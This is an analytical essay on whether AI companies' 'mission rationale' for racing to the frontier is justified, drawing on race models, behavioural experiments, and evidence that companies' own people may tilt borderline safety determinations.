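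Fear of a German bomb had brought many of Rotblat's colleagues to Los Alamos, but by the time that reason disappeared, they had other reasons to stay. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he wrote that the most common was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

AI companies can watch each other much better than the Allies could watch Germany, because anyone can test the models their rivals sell. They are therefore less likely to make a mistake as large as the one about the German bomb, although outsiders know little about a company's unreleased models. The parallel with the people who stayed is more worrying. A company that races because of a careless rival should be able to say what news about that rival would make it slow down. Amodei has said that Anthropic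 would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is about the technology, so news that rivals were further behind, or more careful, than Anthropic had thought would not meet it.

### What can a leader do with a lead?

If the most careful company leads, it can lower the total risk by influencing its rivals or using the time its lead gives it for safety work.

Influence is the easier of the two to check. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish their own frameworks. So rivals did copy the practice, and this is probably the best single piece of evidence for the race to the top.

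The spread of Anthropic's safety framework is much weaker evidence that the careful company has to lead. In September 2023 the strongest public model was OpenAI's GPT-4, and Anthropic was behind. Its framework spread anyway, which fits Amodei's remark that the race to the top works to some extent for companies that aren't in front. Others were also pushing for such frameworks. The evaluators now known as METR helped develop the idea, and the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before its November summit at Bletchley Park. Publishing a framework may also change little, since xAI and Meta had both published one by the time they received their D grades.

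Laws followed as well. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before the legislature passed it, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) reports that Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. A voluntary practice became a legal duty in a little over two years, though nobody knows how much of this lawmakers would have done without Anthropic's example. The laws also mostly hold companies to rules the companies write themselves, and they don't limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

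More recently, Anthropic was ahead when it committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026. Later that month, six companies signed the White House accord, which also calls for outside evaluators. This order fits the race to the top, but the Hugging Face break-in had just given everyone another reason to act.

The core of Alexander's Plan C is using the lead for safety work, and the disagreement is about how much time that work needs. Alexander's examples are leads of two and six months. Amodei hopes for a year or two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead over China. If he is right, a few months at the end would help only a little.

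Plan C also requires the leader to stop when stopping is hardest. A company close to building superintelligence, with a careless rival two months behind, would have its strongest reason yet to keep going. Someone who has argued for years that the company must not lose its lead would then have to argue for using it up by stopping.

### How much danger does racing add?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. The paper rejects this case, arguing that racing has smaller benefits than its supporters think, raises several risks for the racer too, and makes opponents more likely to race. The last point matters most here, because someone who treats rivals' speed as fixed will underestimate the harm of speeding up.

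Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could build powerful AI if it ignored safety. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would avoid disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

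The model also includes "enmity" (*e*), which measures how much a team minds a rival's safe success. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins safely, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Its expected payoff is then roughly *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety level at or below Δ/*e* to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of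 disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.2, the same lead allows complete safety.

Adding teams raises the chance of disaster because it narrows the gap between the best two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams can become more dangerous when they know more about each other's capabilities.

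OpenAI's founders showed something like enmity in this sense when they feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, since they would have minded DeepMind's success even if its AI had worked safely. The mission rationale is different, because it objects to the rival's carelessness. The same scoring rule shows what that implies. Take a careful company that has no enmity at all and faces a rival sure to choose a safety level of 0.3:

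| Careful company's position | Safety level it must stay below to win | Effect of its racing to win |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 0.2 | 0.5 | The winner is safer than the rival would be |
| Level | 0.3 | No gain |
| Behind by 0.1 | 0.2 | The winner is more dangerous than the rival would be |

In this example, racing helps only to the extent that the careful company already has a lead. This supports racing by a company that can stay ahead without cutting much safety, and counts against cutting corners to catch up. Even the leading company gives up half of the safety it would have chosen without the rival.

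### How people behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people act under this kind of pressure. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other player. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each time. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

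Unsafe choices built up a risk that the winner would lose everything. For a player who chose Unsafe in every round, this risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held.

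The players may have had good reason to take risks. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the rival always plays Safe, and the maximum risk is 90%. A player who also always plays Safe shares the prize and ends with 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once has a 10% risk of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, for an average of about 99 points. The rival can reason the same way, and then both take risks without either getting ahead.

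Fernández Domingos and Han found that the clearest predictor of unsafe play was the rival's previous choice. In one of their analyses, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players who were falling behind also seemed to take more risks, as the paper's title says, but the evidence for this is weak because the effect was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The researchers hadn't planned either analysis in advance, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

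The finding about rivals fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that racing provokes others to race. It is less informative about the mission rationale, because each player's risk affected only that player, so nobody could race to stop a careless rival from harming everyone. Every player also had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how much safer people would have been without one.

### What one company's restraint achieves

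In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a race between three identical companies that each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. A company that speeds up improves its chance of winning the market, but Gan assumes that it takes into account only a third of the danger it adds by doing so.

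Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a full-speed race would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A rule that bound all three companies would stretch the period to 69 months. The table below gives the main results.

| Situation in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
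|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% each | 75% |
| One nearly stops, two race on | 0.06% for one, 35% for each of the others | 57% |
| Three race, but each spends 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% each | 54% |
| Only two companies race | 11% each | 53% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% each | 6% |

One company's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which is 27% of what the common rule achieves. That reduction is large if the catastrophe is anywhere near as bad as Gan supposes, though supporters of the mission rationale could cite the 27% figure as proof that stopping alone achieves little. By the model's formula, about 14 of the 18 points come from removing most of the company's own third of the danger, and the other 4 come from its rivals slowing down.

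Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether those 14 points are real. Gan assumes that when one company holds back, its share of the danger disappears. A believer in the mission rationale would expect that company's customers, staff and investors to move to its rivals, and some of the danger to move with them. In Gan's model, rivals slow down a little when one company nearly stops, but he shows that they can speed up after a small act of restraint if the market prize is small enough compared with the rest of their value.

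The table also raises doubts about the race to the top. Even if a careful company persuaded every rival to spend five times as much on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall by only 21 percentage points, slightly more than if the company had nearly stopped on its own. The drop would be this small because the companies would respond to having safer models by racing faster. Adding a third company that is no more careful than the other two raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%.

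As Gan says, his inputs are illustrative. He set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race as fast as he had assumed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers it, to about 4%, but the reduction shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The bigger limitation here is that his three companies are identical, while the mission rationale is a claim about a company that is more careful than the others.

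The argument therefore depends largely on how much the companies differ in safety. If the next in line were far more dangerous, keeping it out of first place could justify moving much faster. The ratings and the break-ins suggest a smaller difference between the top companies, and the models suggest that moving faster adds substantial risk. On this evidence, the argument is a reasonably good reason to keep some careful company among the leaders, but a poor reason for one fairly careful company to try to stay a few weeks ahead of another.

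### George and the weapons laboratory

Even if the numbers favoured racing, an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) gives a reason to think that they wouldn't settle the matter. In the example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. He is in poor health, and he has small children and a wife whose job is straining the family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the work will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to a chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

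If only the results count, George should obviously take the job, since his family gains and the weapons arrive later. Williams thought this was far from obvious. By that reasoning, George is as responsible for what the zealous chemist would do as for what he does himself, whereas Williams held that each person is "specially responsible" for their own actions. On his view, George would bear a responsibility for weapons he made himself, believing that nobody should make them, that he would not bear for the other chemist's.

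A strong reply is that the victims of a nerve agent wouldn't care whether George had kept his principles. Williams accepted that consequences can sometimes outweigh principles. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 prisoners by shooting one, and Williams supposed that Jim should probably shoot. George's case suggests that careful people who build dangerous AI are responsible for what they build even if someone worse would otherwise build it, but it doesn't prove that they must refuse. Mowshowitz also puts the burden of proof on the builders, writing that anyone who helps to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason".

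AI companies' position is harder to defend than George's in one way. George would do some good by taking the job because he would work slowly, but a company at the frontier can't work slowly, since it has to keep up with the zealous competitor to hold its place. George would be in the same position if he could keep the job only by producing weapons at least as fast as the other man.

The older chemist also never asks George to certify that anything is safe. A safety lead has to do that, and the other man's zeal doesn't affect whether the certification is true.

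## How could the belief tilt a borderline risk determination?

A rival's zeal can still matter to the decision that follows the certification. To see where it belongs, take a simple rule: go ahead with a release if

*p* × *H* < *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the release causes severe harm, *H* is the size of the harm, and *D* is the cost of waiting. (Strictly, *p* should cover only harm that waiting would prevent, because a delay is pointless if the model will be just as dangerous a month later.)

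Suppose the safety lead sets *H* at 100 and *D* at 2, in arbitrary units. *D* covers lost sales and a month in which customers go without a better model. The highest acceptable *p* is then 2%. The lead's best estimate of *p* is 3%, so the expected harm is 3. That is more than the 2 lost by waiting, so the company should wait.

In real determinations, Anthropic grades many risks in words, and nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe to the nearest percentage point. But using numbers in the example separates how dangerous the model is from how bad a delay would be, two judgments that a phrase like "the risk is acceptable" combines.

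### Counting the rival openly

The mission rationale can enter through *D*. Suppose that waiting would let a more careless rival get ahead, and the safety lead rates the harm from this at 2. The total harm from waiting rises to 4 and the limit rises to 4%, so the company should now proceed at an estimated risk of 3%. The safety lead has done nothing underhand, because the risk estimate is still 3% and anyone who reads the reasoning can see what changed the answer and argue with it.

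The lead might first ask whether a month's delay would really change who is ahead. If the chance of that is only 20%, the rival adds 0.4 to the cost of waiting instead of 2. The limit is then 2.4%, and the answer is again to wait. With these numbers, a release would be justified only if the chance were above 50%. If the lead kept the 20% but thought worse of the rival, the cost of the rival being ahead would have to be above 5 to justify a release.

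The chance depends partly on how close the race is. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A month's delay can therefore change who leads, but in a race that close, a company that loses the lead may also regain it with its next model.

### Counting the rival twice

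The rival can also affect the decision without appearing in the calculation. Suppose the lead leaves *D* at 2 but dreads the rival's release and hopes for a favourable finding, and so reads the disputed transcripts a little more generously. The estimate falls from 3% to 1.9%, and the model passes. The written record contains a finding about the model's abilities and no mention of a rival, so a reviewer can challenge only a judgment call that looks reasonable. The lead may not have noticed that the estimate shifted either.

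This hidden route does the most damage when someone has already openly accounted for the rival. Suppose the true value of *p* is 5% and the argument about the rival is correct, so the limit is 4%. The company should wait, but if wishful reading halves its estimate to 2.5%, it goes ahead.

| | Limit of 2% (rival left out) | Limit of 4% (rival counted openly) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest estimate of 5% | Wait | Wait |
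| Tilted estimate of 2.5% | Wait | Proceed |

The higher limit and the tilted estimate change the answer only when combined. The release is a mistake even for someone who fully accepts the mission rationale, because the 4% limit already accounts for all the harm from the rival's lead. So people who believe in the mission also have reason to worry about a tilted estimate.

A bias that halves estimates changes the decision only if the true risk is between the limit and twice the limit, here between 4% and 8%. A model with a 1% risk would pass with or without the bias, and one with a 20% risk would fail. Bias can also raise estimates. A lead who is terrified of the technology might estimate a true 3% risk as 6% and hold back a model that the rule would release.

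### Arguing for the defence

The task itself may contribute to the pull towards a low estimate. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer usually prepares a safety case, its argument that a system is safe, before a major decision. The people writing it therefore know from the start which conclusion they are meant to support.

This is why *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats the work as motivated reasoning. The paper borrows a distinction from psychology between reasoning toward an accurate answer, whatever it is, and reasoning toward a particular one. The worry is that developers will set out to show that their system is safe instead of asking whether it is.

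The paper compares these developers to defence lawyers, who are supposed to make the best case they can for the accused. The lawyers' bias does little harm in court because a prosecutor argues the other side just as hard. The paper therefore calls for challengers inside and outside the company to look for "defeaters", meaning information that undermines a step in the argument. This safeguard could fail if a challenger also believes that the company must stay at the frontier, because the challenger may then share the developers' bias.

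Small biases can add up in a long argument. The paper examines a fragment of a safety case about hacking, with seven parts, and finds that 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. Suppose the honest figure for each part is 98.6%, which gives only about 91% confidence in the whole. If the writers round each part up by 0.7 percentage points, they roughly halve the total doubt, from 9% to 5%, and reviewers probably wouldn't object to any single change. This calculation assumes that the argument needs all seven parts and that they are independent. Random errors would partly cancel out, but a shared wish to proceed would push all seven estimates upward.

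The paper relies on general psychology, not observations of developers at work, so it gives a reason to expect a tilt but no evidence that one has occurred. AI companies also can't take much reassurance from the common use of safety cases in the nuclear and aviation industries. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases about AI alignment differ significantly from the established practice in those industries.

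### Where judgment comes in

Anthropic made many choices in determining that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the evidence in detail and identifies flaws. These flaws show where a motive to compete with rivals could affect a determination, but they are not evidence of such a motive, and METR did not attribute them to competition.

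A risk determination relies on tests that someone has to choose. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees could have put the chance at 40% and still chosen the most reassuring answer. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%.

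Researchers also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means using better prompts, extra tools or further training to draw out what a model can do. Elicitation can reveal an ability but can't show that the model lacks one, so the result is a minimum. A team that hopes for a low score can get it by stopping early, and may sincerely regard this as a sensible use of time. In the Opus 4.6 survey, employees had to guess how much the model would improve with better tools. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge this upper limit for a model they had spent little time with.

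Results can then be borderline. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up its research but did not yet believe that the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

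METR's own estimate was no more decisive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. People who want to say that the pace has doubled and people who want to deny it can both cite that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain about it. This is about the closest the public record comes to a real borderline case.

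When the evidence is this mixed, much depends on where the burden of proof falls. Five of the 16 employees in the Opus 4.6 survey did not initially choose the lowest answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It accepted the more reassuring answers without a similar follow-up. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscount. It saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

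The decision to stop testing can matter as much as any result. Suppose a model is over a threshold, and each round of tests has a 30% chance of missing this. A team accepts a reassuring round as final but repeats an alarming one in case something went wrong, up to three rounds. If the rounds are independent, the team will wrongly clear the model about 66% of the time, compared with 30% for a single round, even though it ran every round honestly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that engineers who build cars or aircraft software have standards for how much checking a given danger requires. When the paper came out in early 2025, AI developers had no such standard and had to decide for themselves how much was enough.

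A team also has to interpret what its rivals do, because the harm from losing the lead depends on how careless those rivals are. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and companies usually keep it secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted companies to use loss to set common limits. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

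Readers could see this generously, as OpenAI giving up secrets for the sake of cooperation, or suspiciously, as OpenAI promoting a yardstick that suits it. Someone who wants to justify staying ahead has a reason to prefer the suspicious reading, because losing the lead to a careful rival does less harm, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

### A letter from a former employee

Shaya Zarkesh says that this incentive exists at Anthropic. He joined the company in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. He left around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (November 26, 2026), he writes that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

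Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that its employees are unusually altruistic. He thinks these motives can make compromises on safety easier to justify, because people who believe their company will do more good than its competitors see keeping it ahead as altruistic. He was gradually disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

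He then describes an incentive to think badly of competitors. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead, so a kinder view of OpenAI would weaken its case for moving fast. He thinks individuals have a similar incentive, because people whose identity rests on doing good find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful. As he saw competitors come to share Anthropic's concerns, he found that possibility harder to dismiss. He writes that he did not fully appreciate "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" until he had left.

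In the decision rule, the bias Zarkesh describes would affect *D*, which measures how bad it would be for the rival to lead. With an estimate of 3% and a 20% chance that a delay would change who leads, the safety lead could justify a release by setting *D* above 5 instead of at 2, even after reading every test result correctly. The safety lead could therefore be open about counting rivals and still rely on a biased view of them.

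Anthropic's response to the loss figures fits this account only in part. Zarkesh called OpenAI's disclosure "a true olive branch". He objected that Amodei had given it only one sentence in his November essay, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter. But that sentence praised the disclosure as a step towards a way of measuring capabilities, according to another Chinese report, 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026). On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further, calling the disclosure "a valuable contribution" and publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in return.

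Kaplan also listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Zarkesh had predicted that there would be reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism, and that even Anthropic might struggle to separate such arguments from its competitive interests. The drawbacks may still be real. Zarkesh himself calls loss a very rough indicator of how much harm a model can do, and accepts that OpenAI may have chosen it because it suits OpenAI.

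The letter is good evidence that at least one capable insider felt this pull and did not recognise it at the time. It is more credible because Zarkesh includes himself in the criticism and gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for costly decisions. One of these, StanislavKrym reports, delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. According to IT之家, Zarkesh also concedes that Anthropic has historical reasons for distrusting OpenAI.

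But Zarkesh ran research infrastructure, and he doesn't describe any risk determination that came out wrong. The high bar is his impression, and a colleague in the same meetings might have seen ordinary prudence. His view also changed during three months of conversations with employees of other companies, people in AI safety and journalists, who have their own biases. Because he quit on principle, he has a reason to remember the job as compromised, though colleagues who stayed also have a reason to see it more favorably.

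In another resignation letter, reported by VKTR, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". This is consistent with Zarkesh's account but adds little to it, because many other pressures could explain what Sharma saw.

### Good intentions as a licence

Ben Thompson, who writes about the business of technology, describes a different effect in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. He argues that Anthropic sincerely believes that it alone is worried enough about superintelligence, and that this belief excuses "decision after decision, policy after policy" that look cynical or naive from outside. On this view, people who are sure of their good intentions demand less justification for what they do. The safety lead could start to accept being "the careful ones" in place of evidence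 that this particular model is safe.

One of Thompson's examples is a data policy that Anthropic announced when it released Claude Fable 5. To catch people who were getting around the model's safeguards, Anthropic would keep all usage data for 30 days, even for business customers to whom it had promised to keep none. Because the data is so valuable, Thompson suspects that Anthropic will eventually train on it, despite saying it would not. Anthropic later reversed the policy, and Zarkesh counts the reversal as a case of safety giving way to competition. Either of them could be right, but if adopting the policy and dropping it both count as signs of self-serving reasoning, the policy isn't much use as evidence.

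Thompson is also inferring a company's state of mind from its public conduct. A data policy is far from enough to support his broader conclusion that Anthropic's leaders effectively want power over everything and everyone. His narrower point about licence is plausible, and it could be true even if everyone involved is sincere.

### Isn't it right to think about rivals?

A defender of the mission rationale could reply that a safety lead who ignored rivals would be irresponsible. If the aim is to lower total risk to the world, it matters who leads AI development. Even critics who want AI development to pause take rivals into account, as Lifland does when he plans for talks with China failing. Nate Soares, writing as So8res, says he has no "confident answer" on whether racing more safely than the competition is moral.

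This reply is correct, which is why the rule includes rivals in *D*. But someone who has raised the limit from 2% to 4% because of a rival has already fully accounted for this argument.

If the rival's model will give an amateur the same help with a weapon next week, the company's own release may add less harm than it seems to, and *p* should be lower. Some safety frameworks have rival clauses that allow for this reasoning. But the rival's model affects only how much harm the release adds, not what the company's own model can do. The lead can record separately that the company's model could help an amateur make a weapon and that a rival's model could too, so that a reader can check each statement. The hidden route begins when thinking about the rival's model makes the lead reluctant to write down that their own is dangerous.

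### Does a motive refute an argument?

A conclusion isn't false just because someone wanted to reach it, so Anthropic's suspicion of OpenAI might be both convenient and accurate. Amodei made a similar point when he defended Anthropic's record in October. As Mowshowitz summarises it, one could suggest ulterior motives for every costly safety decision the company has made.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 finding shows why the distinction matters. METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported this and nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of research in the months since its release. A reader who had rejected the finding because Anthropic wanted it to be true would have been wrong.

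Motives matter more when readers can't check the argument. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that, however long Anthropic's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but outsiders then have to rely on the judgment of people who have seen the evidence, and what those people hope to find affects how much weight their judgment deserves.

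A reader who suspects a tilt can test whether it would matter by doubling the risk estimate and checking whether the determination changes. If the limit is 4%, doubling an estimate of 2.5% puts it over the limit, while an estimate of 1% only rises to 2%. Whether doubling is too harsh or too lenient depends on how strongly commitment to one side distorts judgment, which psychologists have measured in other settings.

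## Do people committed to one side misjudge evidence?

Doubling a risk estimate is a fair check only if taking a side can distort judgment by roughly that much. To measure this, psychologists put people on different sides and give them the same evidence. Often nobody knows the right answer, so the experimenter can't prove any single judgment wrong. But if the sides were assigned at random and the two groups disagree on average, taking a side must have changed how at least one group judged the evidence.

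### One lawsuit, two sides

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, economists at Carnegie Mellon University, ran the best-known series of these experiments with several colleagues in the 1990s. Students worked in pairs on a case in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after an accident. One student plays the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony and background. Before they negotiate, each guesses how much a judge who read the same pages awarded. A close guess earns money or marks, so the students gain nothing by skewing their guesses toward their own side.

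*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that the motorcyclists' guesses of the judge's award were on average almost twice the drivers'. The paper's own experiment used 98 business students. In the 26 pairs who got no advice about judging their own case, the motorcyclist's guess averaged about $21,800 more than the driver's, in a case where the judge had awarded $30,560.

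An earlier experiment in the series tested when the bias sets in. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer had about half of 94 pairs read the case before either person knew which side they were on. The two guesses differed by about $6,900 in those pairs, compared with $18,600 in the pairs who knew their sides from the start. Of the pairs who read the case first, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of the others.

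Taking a side therefore seems to matter most while people are reading. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) likewise trace the bias to people evaluating information selectively. The safety lead can't avoid this by reading first and taking a side later, because the lead knows whose model it is before opening any transcripts.

The true effect may be smaller than the 1995 result. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, people who knew their side before reading settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner count this as a successful replication, even though their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the data, mostly favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They also found that one-sided weighing of the legal arguments accounted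 for the whole effect on settlement, which fits the idea that the bias enters during reading.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 students at two leading American law schools argue a question of law in an insider-trading case in groups of three. Each student was randomly assigned to speak for the government, speak for the defendant or sit as a judge. Half of the students who had spoken for the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had spoken for the defendant. Most of these students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. The gap was about the same among students who had known their role for five days, and a reminder to answer as a neutral observer made no detectable difference.

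The students had no stake in the case and had not chosen their side. But their predictions had no consequences, and they had just argued their side aloud, which may have kept those arguments fresh in their minds. Spamann also points out that a gap of 30 percentage points is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased. Similarly, a few people on a safety team might be strongly biased and the rest not at all.

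### Experts for hire

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie et al., 2013) tested whether professional experience prevents the misjudgments seen in law students. The study used 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts. All of them scored the same offenders' files, but half believed they were working for the prosecution and half for the defence. They used two standard instruments. The PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits, requires a good deal of judgment from the scorer. The Static-99R, which estimates the risk that a sex offender will reoffend, requires less.

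Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The two groups' averages differed by up to 0.85 standard deviations. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the prosecution's experts scored offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R, on average. Murrie's team also compared every possible pairing of a prosecution expert with a defence expert. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary variation should produce less than 3% of the time. The effect was weaker on the Static-99R, which gives the scorer less discretion.

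The setting was unusually realistic. A retired lawyer posed as the attorney in charge and briefed the experts for 15 minutes, they earned $400, and only four of the 108 guessed that it was an experiment. But this realism makes the cause harder to identify, because the attorney appeared to be paying the experts and also gave them a pep talk for his side. Money, loyalty and his arguments could each have affected the scores. Without a neutral group, the experiment also can't show whether scores shifted on one side or both.

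In real trials, lawyers can also choose experts who already agree with them, a effect Murrie's team ruled out by assigning sides at random. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, a survey of 206 forensic psychologists, found that stronger opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases. Safety-focused AI companies probably attract staff in a similar way, since people who find the mission rationale convincing have more reason to apply. Both effects may occur at an AI company, with people joining because they already agree with it and then favouring its side more once they work there.

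A German experiment found a much weaker effect. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. Each read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Those working for the defence rated the allegation's credibility at 20 out of 100 on average, compared with 27 for the alleged victim's side and 28 for the court. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

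The side participants worked for had a clearer effect on which facts they called most important. Those working for the defence emphasised facts that undermined the allegation more than those working for the victim's lawyer did. This effect was small and only just significant. If it is real, people who review expert reports could miss it by comparing only the ratings, because two experts can give similar ratings while one makes a more one-sided case. Otzipka and Volbert suspect that professional habit kept all the ratings low, since German experts have to rule out other explanations before they call an allegation credible.

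Experimenters can't reliably produce this bias. Otzipka and Volbert describe one earlier team that created it with letters from the two sides and another that used the same letters and failed. They also cite evidence that allegiance effects are most apparent when the case evidence is ambiguous, and Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a study that also suggests this. If so, the bias is most worrying in borderline cases, as the decision rule also implies.

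### Auditors and tax advisers

In the first experiment in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five problems that accounting standards did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they worked for an investor considering buying a stake in the company.

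In hard cases, the company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time, while the investor's auditors approved them 21% of the time, an effect size of a little under 0.4. Neither age nor experience made a difference.

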